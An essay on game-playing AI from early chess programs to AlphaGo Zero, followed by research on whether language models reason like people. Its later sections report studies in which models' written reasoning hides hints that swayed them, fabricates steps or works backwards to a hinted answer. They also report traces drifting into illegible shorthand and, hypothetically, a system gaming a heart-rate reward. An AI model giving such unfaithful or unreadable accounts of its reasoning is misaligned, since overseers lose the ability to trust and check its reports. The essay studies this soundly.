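Newell and Simon wrote in *An Example of Human Chess Play* (1964) that chess became a favourite test because of its reputation in the West as a pure contest of intellect. In 1958 they and Shaw had written that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Shannon gave more practical reasons in a 1950 paper on programming a computer to play chess. The rules and the goal are exact, the game is neither trivial nor hopelessly difficult, and people generally believe that playing it well takes thought. He argued that a good chess machine would therefore force us either to admit that machines can think or to narrow what we mean by thinking.

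The weak point is the assumption that a machine needs whatever people need to play well. Nobody could check this assumption until a machine played well.

Chess is hard because positions multiply. Newell and Simon assumed about 30 possible moves in each position and a game of 80 half-moves, a half-move being a move by one side. That gives 30⁸⁰, or about 10¹¹⁸, possible games. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, credits a human player with examining two positions a second and Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, with 200 million. At those speeds, looking at every position a few half-moves ahead would take this long:

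| Half-moves ahead | Positions | Person | Deep Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 900 | 7.5 minutes | almost no time |
| 4 | 810,000 | nearly 5 days | 0.004 seconds |
| 6 | 729 million | 11.6 years | 3.6 seconds |
| 8 | 656 billion | about 10,400 years | 55 minutes |

Shannon described two ways for a program to choose a move. The first is to look at every move to a fixed depth and score the final positions, for example by counting 9 for a queen and 1 for a pawn. The program then works backwards from those scores, assuming that each side will choose the move best for itself, a procedure called *minimax*. The second is to look only at promising moves and follow them further.

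### Searching as players do

Newell, Shaw and Simon chose the selective method for their 1958 program because people use it. The program worked from a short list of goals, such as keeping the balance of material and controlling the centre. Each goal had a routine that proposed moves to serve it. The program examined the proposals in turn and played the first one that was acceptable, without looking for a better one.

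There was good psychological evidence for this design. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked players, from club level to grandmaster, to think aloud while choosing a move. Summarising his work, Newell and Simon found no evidence that a player considers more than a hundred positions in up to fifteen minutes of analysis. Players might not have mentioned every position, but Newell and Simon thought this could at most double the figure. Schaeffer's figure of two positions a second would come to 1,800 in fifteen minutes, so it overestimates human speed. Newell and Simon concluded that programs searching thousands of positions were almost certainly "proceeding quite differently from humans".

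Selective search could also be powerful. One program found a forced checkmate eight moves deep after examining only 52 branches. It looked first at moves that left the opponent the fewest replies, which makes sense because a mating attack has to leave the opponent little choice.

Most chess positions have no such rule. The 1958 program played poorly, and although Simon and Newell predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years, it took forty. De Groot's results suggest why. His strong players examined about as many positions as his weaker ones, but they were better at reproducing a position after seeing it for a few seconds. Grandmasters did this perfectly. Much of their skill apparently lay in recognising what was important on the board before they searched, and nobody knew how to write that down as rules. Without that judgement, a program that considered only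 a few moves would sometimes miss the best one.

### Looking at everything

The alternative was to stop ignoring moves. McCarthy (1997), in *AI as Sport*, dates this change to about 1969 and says it improved programs because they no longer threw away good moves. David Slate and Larry Atkin, who wrote the leading American program of the 1970s at Northwestern University, say they switched in 1973.

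A shortcut called *alpha-beta pruning* made this practical. Suppose a program has found a move that keeps the game level, then finds that the opponent's first reply to a second move wins a queen. The second move is already worse than the first, so the program can drop it without examining the other replies. At best, this cuts the 656 billion positions at eight half-moves to about 1.6 million. Unlike people's selection of which moves to consider, pruning can't change the final choice. McCarthy recalled recommending the method at the Dartmouth workshop to Alex Bernstein, who was writing a chess program at IBM and was unconvinced.

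Chess programs then became stronger by searching deeper, with hardly any new ideas about chess. In 1982 Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle, reported matches between versions that differed only in how far they looked ahead. Each extra half-move was worth roughly 200 rating points, although the gain shrank as the search got deeper. A player rated 200 points higher than an opponent can expect to score about three-quarters of the points in a match.

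Chinook, a draughts program that Schaeffer's group began in 1989, also succeeded without trying to imitate human strategy. *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* (American Scientist, 2012) contrasts it with a program that Arthur Samuel began at IBM in the early 1950s, which learned from its wins and losses. Chinook looked at least 19 half-moves ahead and stored the correct result for every position with eight or fewer pieces, more than 443 billion of them. By 2007 the group had proved that the game is a draw if both sides play perfectly, which no human player could have established by playing.

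### Deep Blue

In May 1997 Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, by two wins to one with three draws. Its builders, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, described the machine in *Deep Blue* (2002). It had 480 special chess chips spread over 30 linked processors. It searched about 100 million positions a second when play was sharp and 200 million when it was quiet, and averaged 126 million in the longer searches of the match. It looked about 12 half-moves ahead along every line of play and followed forcing sequences, such as a series of checks and captures, much further.

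"Brute force" only partly describes Deep Blue, which also contained a great deal of human chess knowledge. Its chips recognised some 8,000 features of a position, such as a rook on an open file, and added up their values. Grandmasters had helped to prepare its opening moves, and it could also draw on statistics from 700,000 master games. But it did not use this knowledge as human players do, to decide which moves to ignore.

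Many computer scientists were surprised. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) admitted telling his students a year earlier that a computer would need many more years to challenge the best players. He dismissed the claim that the machine was not really thinking about chess, comparing it to denying that an aeroplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings.

McCarthy (1989) complained in a draft paper that chess programming had taken on the character of a sport and a business. The Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had called chess the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly that geneticists use in experiments. In his 1997 review, McCarthy wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing, which would have produced some science but mainly very fast flies.

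McCarthy listed the human methods that competitive chess programmers had given up. People select which moves to examine. They reject a move because a similar one failed in a similar position, whereas programs rejected the same moves millions of times. They also divide the board into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side, analyse each more or less separately and then consider how they interact. McCarthy imagined chess on a board 8 squares by 32, on which people would play almost as well as before but existing programs could no longer search deeply. He proposed tournaments with severe limits on computation, perhaps one second a move on identical personal computers, so that programmers could win only by having better ideas.

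McCarthy's complaint is persuasive if the purpose of computer chess is to understand intelligence. IBM's purpose was to win, and selection by human-style rules had been worse at winning for a quarter of a century. He also made a testable prediction. He said programs played Go badly because Go makes it "absolutely necessary" to partition the board, and nobody knew how to make computers do this effectively.

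### The move that Kasparov misread

Kasparov won the first game of the 1997 match. Near the end of it, Deep Blue was in a losing position and made a rook move that lost immediately. Campbell told the radio journalist Foo (2014), in *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, that the machine had been calculating the move that would hold out longest, but a bug made it switch at the last second to a very bad one. He had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night looking for the logic behind the move. According to the writer Nate Silver, whom Boyd quotes in a University of Houston broadcast, Kasparov decided that the odd move "must be a sign of superior intelligence", and it badly shook his confidence.

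The bug is well attested. In *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, BB+, a contributor to a computer chess forum, quotes Hsu's own book about the match. Hsu wrote that the same fault had already made a smaller version of the machine lose a pawn in a training game, and that this time it replaced the move the machine had selected with one that lost at once. Campbell calls the substitute a random move, which goes a little further than Hsu's passage. Another contributor, who had read Hsu's manuscript before publication, had doubted the story but admitted being wrong.

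The effect on Kasparov is much less certain. His spokesman, Mig Greengard, told Foo that Kasparov called the idea ridiculous and said the move did not influence his later play. By Greengard's account, the damage came in the second game, when Kasparov set a trap that computers usually fell for and Deep Blue avoided it with a very strong, quiet move. ChessBase's *Deep Blue's cheating move* also treats the two incidents separately, and identifies the second-game move as the one that led Kasparov to allege that a grandmaster had intervened. Later in that game Deep Blue made a weak move, and Kasparov resigned in a position that his supporters soon decided he could have drawn.

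Some retellings merge the two games. Distillations' *Thinking Machines* applies Greengard's question of how something could "play like God, then play like an idiot in the same game" to the bug in the first game, but Greengard was talking about the second. The popular story that one random move defeated the world champion is a theory of Campbell's and Silver's that Kasparov denied. Campbell and Greengard agree that Kasparov missed his chance of a draw because he thought the machine was too good to have allowed it.

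Both incidents show that a single move reveals little about the process behind it. In the second game, Kasparov saw human-like behaviour and inferred that a human was behind it. If Silver is right about the first game, Kasparov also mistook a malfunction for deep calculation. He would have needed the machine's records to tell the difference.

### AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. The first player has 361 possible moves, which made Go hard to program. A worse problem was that nobody could write a good rule for scoring positions, because a player can't judge a position by counting stones.

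In 2006 programmers found a partial answer in *Monte Carlo tree search*. The program plays the game to the end many times with largely random moves, counts how often each side wins, and spends more of its trials on moves that have done well so far. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, recalls how strange this seemed to researchers who had grown up with minimax, because the method deliberately leaves moves out. Monte Carlo tree search brought programs to strong amateur level, where they stayed for years. Experts thought beating the best professionals was at least a decade away when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016.

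DeepMind researchers led by David Silver had described the system that January in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. They built it in stages.

They first trained a neural network to predict the next move in about 30 million positions from games between strong human players on an internet server. It was right 57 per cent of the time. This *policy network* was in effect a model of human behaviour, like Centaur. It gave the program a sense of which moves deserve attention, which the chess programmers of 1958 could not write down.

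In the next stage, self-play, a copy of the network played against earlier versions of itself, and reinforcement learning made the moves from won games more likely. The trained copy beat the original network in 80 per cent of games. The researchers then had it play 30 million more games, took one position from each, and trained a second network, the *value network*, to predict who would win from that position.

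The last stage combined the networks with tree search. At each position in its search, AlphaGo followed the move *a* with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)}$$

- *Q(a)* is the average result of the trials of that move so far, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.
- *P(a)* is the probability that the policy network gave the move.
- *N* is the number of trials from the position, and *N(a)* the number that began with this move.
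- *c* is a constant that sets how readily the program tries neglected moves.

When a trial reached a new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game. After thousands of trials, it played the move it had tried most often.

Suppose *c* is 5, and that after 10,000 trials nearly all have gone to a familiar move with a probability of 0.4 and an average result of 0.02. The second term has shrunk to 0.02, so the move's total is 0.04. An untried move with a probability of only 0.0001 has a *Q* of 0, but its second term has grown to 0.05, so the program tries it. If the result is good, its *Q* goes up and more trials follow; otherwise, the program goes back to the familiar move. The search therefore starts with moves that humans tend to play, but can move away from them if others get better results.

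Something like this evidently happened on move 37 of the second game against Lee. AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally above one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Professionals would expect such a move on the fourth line, and one commentator thought it was a mistake. Fan Hui, the European champion, who had lost to AlphaGo the previous October, told Cade Metz of *Wired* that it was "not a human move", and then called it beautiful. Silver looked up the system's figures and told Metz that AlphaGo had estimated a one in ten thousand chance that a human would play there.

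That number measures how unusual the move was for people, not how good it was or whether they could understand it. In the fourth game Lee played a brilliant move, the 78th, which AlphaGo had also given about one chance in ten thousand. AlphaGo then played badly and lost.

AlphaGo was more like a person than Deep Blue was in one respect. Silver and colleagues reported that it examined thousands of times fewer positions against Fan than Deep Blue did against Kasparov, because it chose them better and judged them more accurately. Human data still seemed useful at this point, since they found that the network trained only on human games was better at suggesting moves to the search than the stronger network improved by self-play. They suspected that this was because people consider a more varied range of promising moves.

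### AlphaGo Zero

A year later DeepMind stopped training on human games. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaGo Zero, which started with the rules of Go and a neural network that played at random. For each position, the network produced move probabilities and an estimate of who would win. Tree search used these to find better moves than the network could alone. Training then adjusted the network to predict the moves the search selected and the eventual winner. The improved network guided the next search, and the cycle repeated.

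After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none. But the new system also had a better network design, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of human data. A match against AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison, because Master used the same type of network and learning method but started from human games and some hand-made features. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master by 89 games to 11.

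The researchers also trained a network of the same design only to predict professional moves. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero did but played worse. AlphaGo Zero seemed to be learning a strategy of its own. It rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, but it was slow to master the ladder, a zigzag chase across the board that human beginners learn in their first lessons.

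McCarthy's prediction about partitioning was wrong as advice to programmers, since nobody programmed either system to divide the board into parts. The networks may have learned to do something equivalent in training, because their early layers process small neighbourhoods of points, but if so, the designers did not have to understand the method.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, drew a general moral in a short essay of 2019, *The Bitter Lesson*. His argument has four premises:

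1. The cost of computation keeps falling exponentially, so over a little more than the length of a typical research project, far more of it becomes available.
2. Researchers who build their own knowledge of a subject into a system get better results in the short run, and find the work satisfying.
3. In the long run such systems stop improving, and the built-in knowledge can make it harder to take advantage of more computation.
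4. Search and learning go on improving as computation grows, and eventually overtake them.

Sutton concluded that researchers should build AI systems with general methods for discovering things, without adding what people have already discovered. He drew his examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The lesson is bitter because the researchers who lost had usually thought hardest about how people do the task.

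The second premise is the least controversial. Go provides excellent evidence for the third and fourth, because AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero differed mainly in the human knowledge they started with. Chess is a less clear case because, although search did overtake selection by human-style rules, Deep Blue won with grandmasters' opening moves and 8,000 features that people had chosen.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson*. He questioned whether computation would keep getting cheaper at the old rate, and pointed out that human ingenuity had moved elsewhere, for example into the design of networks. Networks that recognise images work well partly because their designers built in the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears in the picture. AlphaGo Zero supports his point about ingenuity, since its designers gave it a similar structure and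 used the fact that a Go position keeps its meaning when the board is rotated. They measured a gain of about 600 rating points from each of two changes to the network's design.

Sutton can accept most of this, since a structure that suits any image or any board is far more general than a rule about rooks. But he is then only advising designers to build in less structure, without specifying how much less, and some of the structure they keep will reflect what people know about the problem.

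The machine-learning researcher Max Welling argued, also in 2019, that where experience is scarce or success is hard to measure, the knowledge people already have may be worth much more than it was in Go. A Go program has a perfect simulator, so it can play millions of games at almost no risk. The rules never change, and the winner is always clear. A doctor trying out treatments has none of these advantages.

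### Learning from experience

Language models only partly fit the bitter lesson. They depend on general learning and enormous amounts of computation, as Sutton recommends, but they learn from a record of what people have already discovered. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton argued that high-quality human text is running out, and that a system trained to imitate people can't find what no person has yet found. They proposed that systems learn mainly from the results of their own actions, as AlphaGo Zero did.

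Silver and Sutton thought such systems should learn over months or years, not in short separate conversations, and should act through computers and instruments as well as words. They thought the systems' rewards should come from measured effects instead of a person's opinion of an answer, because a person judging an untried plan may reject a good idea that looks wrong. A health assistant, for example, might learn from a user's heart rate and sleep. Silver and Sutton also expected systems to find ways of reasoning that suit machines better than human language does.

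The idea has worked best where a computer can check the answer. Silver and Sutton's example was DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then produced 100 million more through reinforcement learning. In 2024 AlphaProof and a geometry program together reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a language model trained by rewarding correct final answers, mainly in mathematics and programming, with no human examples of how to reason. Its score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent.

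Unlike AlphaGo Zero, R1-Zero began as a model already trained on human text. Its working also tended to mix languages and was hard to read. DeepSeek added several thousand readable examples to the training of the version it meant people to use, so that they could follow its answers.

Mathematics and programming are also the subjects most like games, since a proof checker or a test can determine whether an attempt succeeded. Heart rate is a much poorer score, because a system might improve it by discouraging its user from exercising. Silver and Sutton proposed letting users adjust what the system optimises as they see the results. This should help when users can spot a mistake quickly, but may not when the harm takes years to appear.

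### How amateurs beat superhuman Go programs

A clear score doesn't guarantee that a system learns everything the game requires. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, a free program that is stronger than any human player. KataGo learned by self-play, with methods based on AlphaGo Zero's. The researchers froze its weights and trained a second program solely to beat it, using less than 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker won more than 97 per cent of its games, even when KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level.

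Ordinary amateurs could beat the attacker at Go. Its main strategy uses the rule that a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker makes a small, secure group and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's own stones form a ring. It then surrounds the ring from the outside while also playing elsewhere. KataGo does not defend the ring in time and loses all of it.

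People can also use the trick. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help, as the *Financial Times* reported in February 2023. He said the trick was not very difficult to learn. A human opponent would normally notice it before it worked.

KataGo trained by playing itself, so it mostly met positions that players like itself produce, and large rings of stones are rare in them. A method of judging whether a group is safe can therefore be right in almost every game and still fail on a ring. The network may pass information from each stone to its neighbours and, on a closed loop, count the same empty points repeatedly, but nobody has established this. Searching further reduced KataGo's losses but did not eliminate them.

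The comparison with people is slightly unfair, because no one has trained an opponent over millions of games against a grandmaster who could not learn from them. Such an opponent might find weaknesses just as strange. But a professional who lost one ring of stones this way would be unlikely to lose a second, while KataGo, with fixed weights, can lose the same way every time. KataGo plays far above the human level on average, yet in these positions it gets wrong an elementary judgement that amateurs make routinely.

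KataGo's developers added examples of the attack to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested this defence and two others. Newly trained attackers still won 91 per cent of games against the improved KataGo, 81 per cent against a version that had gone through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and 78 per cent against one with a different type of network. Most of the reliable attacks were new variations on the ring. People learn from the rules that connected stones live or die together, whatever their shape. The defended programs had learned to handle particular examples, but apparently not this general idea.

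## Whether language models reason as people do

AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games, whereas language models at first learn almost entirely from text that people wrote, much of which shows people working through problems. Many models are then trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers however the model reaches them. A language model may therefore have learned human ways of reasoning along with human sentences, or it may have found other ways to produce the same sentences.

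Whether language models reason as people do may depend on which aspect of the models we examine. Researchers have studied the computation inside the network, the reasoning that models write out, how models relate concepts and allocate effort, and the mistakes they make.

### Following an answer through the network

The obvious way to find out what a network is doing would be to watch its units one at a time, but most units respond to several unrelated things. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describe how a team at Anthropic got round this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. They worked in four steps:

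1. They trained a substitute for part of the network. It has 30 million *features*, only a few of which are active at once, and it approximately reproduces what the original units compute.
2. They looked at the passages of text in which a feature was active and gave it a label, such as "Texas".
3. For a particular prompt, they drew a graph of how the active features influenced one another and the answer, and removed the ones that hardly mattered.
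4. They went back to the original model, turned groups of features up or down, and checked whether the answer changed as the graph predicted.

The last step is essential because the graph describes the substitute, which might work differently from the original. For example, the researchers asked Claude to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to give "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento". So Claude does use Texas as an intermediate step, as a person probably would, although the graph also contains a shortcut that bypasses it.

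The method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. These cases can show that a mechanism exists in this model, but not how common it is.

### Adding 36 and 59

When Claude adds 36 and 59, it follows two paths at once. One path estimates the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other finds the exact last digit, which is 5 because the numbers end in 6 and 9. Together the two paths give 95.

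This method works without carrying a digit because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate of the sum that is less than five out is enough to pick the right one. Claude gets the tens digit from that estimate, whereas a child who adds in columns gets it by adding three, five and the one she carried.

Parts of Claude's method for addition resemble people's. Lindsey and colleagues point out that many people have also memorised the addition table for one-digit numbers, and people can estimate a sum. Claude also reuses memorised sums in other tasks, as people do. The same "6 plus 9" feature was active when Claude was completing a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year of a volume is 1959 plus its number, so volume 36 came out in 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for "9 plus 9", the model changed the year to 1998.

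Schools, however, teach children to add column by column, not to run an estimate and a last-digit calculation in parallel, and the two approaches should produce different errors. A child who forgets to carry into the tens column gets a total that is ten too low, while a bad estimate could make the answer ten too low or ten too high. Researchers could test this by comparing errors, as Newell and Simon recommended, but they would need a model that makes many mistakes in addition.

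The researchers also asked Claude how it got 95. It replied, "I added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1, then added the tens". They traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same features active, so the model had not switched to the school method. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add separately from learning to explain addition, which it did by imitating explanations in its training text. Nothing in that text showed it how to add inside a network.

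### Choosing the rhyme first

The best evidence that language models work somewhat as people do comes from verse. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude plans a rhyme before it writes the line. Given "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had set out to show that Claude, which produces one word at a time, improvises until it reaches the end of the line and only then looks for a rhyme.

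Instead, the researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. They then inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and in 70 per cent of cases the line ended in the corresponding word. One couplet, about moonlight and a peaceful night, came to include "a lone white rabbit".

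People who write rhyming verse often choose the rhyme first too, so the process seems human-like at this coarse level. But the comparison relies on casual knowledge of how people write, not on evidence like the student's protocol that Newell and Simon used. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so either the model doesn't always plan or their method sometimes misses the plan.

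### How much a model can do without writing

Claude did all this without writing down any reasoning. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and their co-authors measured how far models can get this way ("CoT" means chain of thought, another name for a reasoning trace). They estimated how long people need for the questions that a model answers correctly half the time with no written reasoning. That time has doubled roughly every year, and for GPT-5.5 it is about three minutes.

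Simon and Newell thought that a person's elementary mental steps take tens or hundreds of milliseconds each, so a person could take several hundred in three minutes, and perhaps thousands. A network computes in layers, each of which uses the output of the one before. The largest version of Llama 3.1 has 126 layers, and OpenAI doesn't publish the figure for GPT-5.5. Unless most of a person's steps are wasted, a model that answers straight away has to do many of them at the same time or replace them with something it has already learned, so at this level of detail its process can hardly be the same as ours.

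Models that write out their reasoning avoid this limit, because each word they write allows further computation. Since GPT-4, the length of tasks that models can complete has grown about twice as fast with written reasoning as without it.

### Whether the trace gives the real reasons

A language model's written reasoning, or trace, resembles a transcript of a person thinking aloud. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind behind coherent text, much as people see faces in clouds. Phrases like "wait, let me check" can encourage readers to see a mind behind a trace. Researchers call a trace *faithful* if it mentions what actually influenced the answer, and they usually test this by planting an influence and checking whether the trace mentions it.

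The experimenter asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint, such as a remark that the user believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint presumably caused the switch, and the experimenter checks whether the model's reasoning trace mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint. When a hint had swayed the model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

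Young repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions. The share of hints that a model acknowledged ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. Models acknowledged 53.9 per cent of the hints in which a user favoured an answer, but only 35.5 per cent of those that appealed to consistency. A keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning traces but only 28.6 per cent of the answers that followed them.

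The exact rates depend on how the responses are classified. Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave results as much as 12.9 percentage points apart. That difference is too small to explain a gap of 50 points between the best and worst models, so faithfulness varies a great deal from one model to another.

People don't always report what influenced them either. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly preferred the pair on the far right. None of them mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. A language model's failure to report an influence therefore doesn't by itself show that it reasons differently from a person. It does mean that the model's written reasoning can leave out a step or a cause even when every sentence in it is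 sensible.

A model could also in effect settle on an answer before writing its trace, which would then play no part in reaching that answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for this in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model with public weights. They stopped each trace at many points and tried to estimate in three ways which answer the model would give. They trained a *probe*, a small program that predicts the final answer from the network's internal numbers, made the model answer immediately, and asked another language model whether the trace so far had indicated an answer.

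On MMLU, a broad exam that mostly tests recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, while the reader of the trace became accurate only much later. On GPQA-Diamond, which asks graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved together. The researchers measured the difference in how fast the probe and the reader improved, with zero meaning that they kept pace. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the reader lagged somewhat behind the probe even on hard questions.

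On easy questions, the models knew the answer before they wrote out the working. Stopping as soon as the probe was confident cut the text by up to 80 per cent on MMLU and up to 30 per cent on the science questions, with similar accuracy. On hard questions, the models mostly needed to write out the working to reach the answer, which is the best evidence that written reasoning can be genuine reasoning.

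Phrases like "wait" are also informative. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost exclusively in traces where the probe's prediction shifted sharply, but the results were inconsistent on whether the phrase and the shift came at the same point.

Anthropic found that the reasoning Claude writes out only sometimes matches its internal computation. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, the researchers found features for the intermediate step it described, the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes described a calculation that the researchers found no sign of inside the network. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to the hinted answer.

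### Traces that stop being readable

Even a faithful reasoning trace is of little use to a reader who can't follow it. During METR's evaluation of GPT-5, some of the model's reasoning contained fragments such as "Ear illusions." In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) try to explain why this happens. They note a milder version in Claude models, which can write "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" where a person would write that only owners can merge.

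Their explanation starts from what training rewards. If a model learns by imitating worked examples, its score suffers whenever its working departs from them. If it learns by reinforcement learning and the reward depends only on the final answer, then any text that leads to the right answer earns the same reward. Sullivan and Koller define a model's *language drift* as

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{z,y} P(z,y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{P(z,y\mid x)}{\pi(z,y\mid x)}\right]$$

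- *x* is a question, *z* a trace and *y* a final answer. The 𝔼 stands for an average over questions.
- *P* is the probability that a person would write that trace and answer.
- *π* is the probability that the model would.

Drift is large when people often write things that the model almost never would. If people give a certain trace and answer half the time, and the model gives them one time in a thousand, that pair alone adds about 3.1 to the drift. Sullivan and Koller prove that training by imitation keeps drift below a finite limit, while training that rewards answers sets no limit.

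Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting drift always limits the reward a model can earn, and conclude that we may have to accept less readable traces to get more capable models. This conclusion goes further than the proof, because their definition of drift counts the answer as well as the trace. Suppose one person in five gets a question wrong. A model that never gets it wrong gives zero probability to something people often write, so its drift is infinite even if all its working is in perfect English. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers. They reply that if human working on a problem is usually wrong, a model that writes the same working and then answers correctly must be using the words in a different sense. But the model could also imitate the few people who get the problem right.

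The researchers trained ten copies of each of three small models on primary-school word problems, five by imitation and five by reward. They then cut the models' reasoning traces short at various points and had other language models guess the answer from the text so far, without seeing the question. For Llama and Gemma, traces from reward training were harder to follow, even when both kinds of training produced about the same accuracy. In one trace, a Llama model confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it. For Qwen, the type of training made almost no difference.

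Sullivan and Koller think Qwen was different because it could already solve many of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering. The other two models had to discover something new, and they began using words in new ways as they did. This fits the theory, but the evidence is limited to only three small models and one set of problems. Separate training runs of the same model also drifted in different directions, so the resulting models had more trouble following each other's traces than following traces from imitation.

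Illegible text in a model's reasoning may still be useful. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2025 study in which removing the illegible parts of traces considerably harmed the models' performance. *The unintelligibility is ours*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the suggestion that such text is more like a person's private shorthand than an alien language. One contributor expects such text to become rarer as long as plain English is more efficient, and observes that newer models seem to produce less of it than OpenAI's older o3.

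Researchers have also not agreed on what makes a reasoning trace readable. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that some studies ask people whether they can follow a trace, while others ask a strong AI model to judge. A trace can be coherent line by line and still skip a step that only a strong model could fill in. A mathematician's notes can likewise skip steps that a student can't fill in, and we don't conclude from this that the mathematician thinks in an inhuman way.

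### Similar concepts and similar effort

Psychologists can map how people organise concepts by asking them to judge similarity. In one common task, a participant sees three things, such as a cat, a lion and a hammer, and picks the odd one out. From enough of these answers, researchers can place everything they asked about in a space where similar things are close together.

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2025), Changde Du and colleagues gave this task to ChatGPT and to a Gemini model that accepts images. They derived a 66-dimensional space from 4.7 million choices about 1,854 objects. Many dimensions had an obvious meaning, such as whether something is an animal or a food, and objects clustered much as they do in spaces based on human choices.

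Qihui Xu and colleagues (2025) found a limit to the resemblance when they compared people's and models' ratings of more than 4,000 words. The models' ratings were close to people's for properties such as how pleasant something is, less close for how it looks or smells, and furthest apart for how people use their bodies to interact with the thing the word names. Models trained on images as well as text came closer to people on visual properties. That is what we would expect if text conveys a good deal about how people arrange their concepts but less about what they learn by smelling and handling things.

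These comparisons look only at a model's answers, which it might produce just by having learned which words people put together. The tracing experiments give some reason to think that models do more than this. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, it used many of the same features in all three languages. In each case, features for smallness and for opposites activated features for largeness, and other features determined the language of the reply.

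Even if a model and a person had the same concepts, they might use them differently, so researchers have also compared their effort. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, Andrea de Varda and colleagues (2025) timed people on seven types of problem, including arithmetic and the ARC puzzles that Chollet devised, and counted how much text a reasoning model wrote on the same problems. Within each type, the model tended to write more on the problems that took people longer. The types also ranked in a similar order, with arithmetic taking the least time and text and the hardest ARC puzzles taking the most.

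The result is striking because nobody had trained the model to spend longer on the problems that take people longer. But it has the same weakness as response-time evidence in psychology, because many procedures slow down on the same problems. A puzzle with more parts requires more work from almost any method. Wang's theorem-prover would also need more steps for a longer formula, though it would not prove it as a student would. The length of the text can also overstate the work, since a model may keep writing after it has settled on an answer, as with Boppana's easy questions.

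A better test would use problems whose difficulty depends on whether they are solved by a human or a machine method. Addition might provide some. Carrying makes a sum harder for people, but if a model relies on an estimate and a last digit, carrying should make the sum little or no harder for it.

### Easy questions that models get wrong

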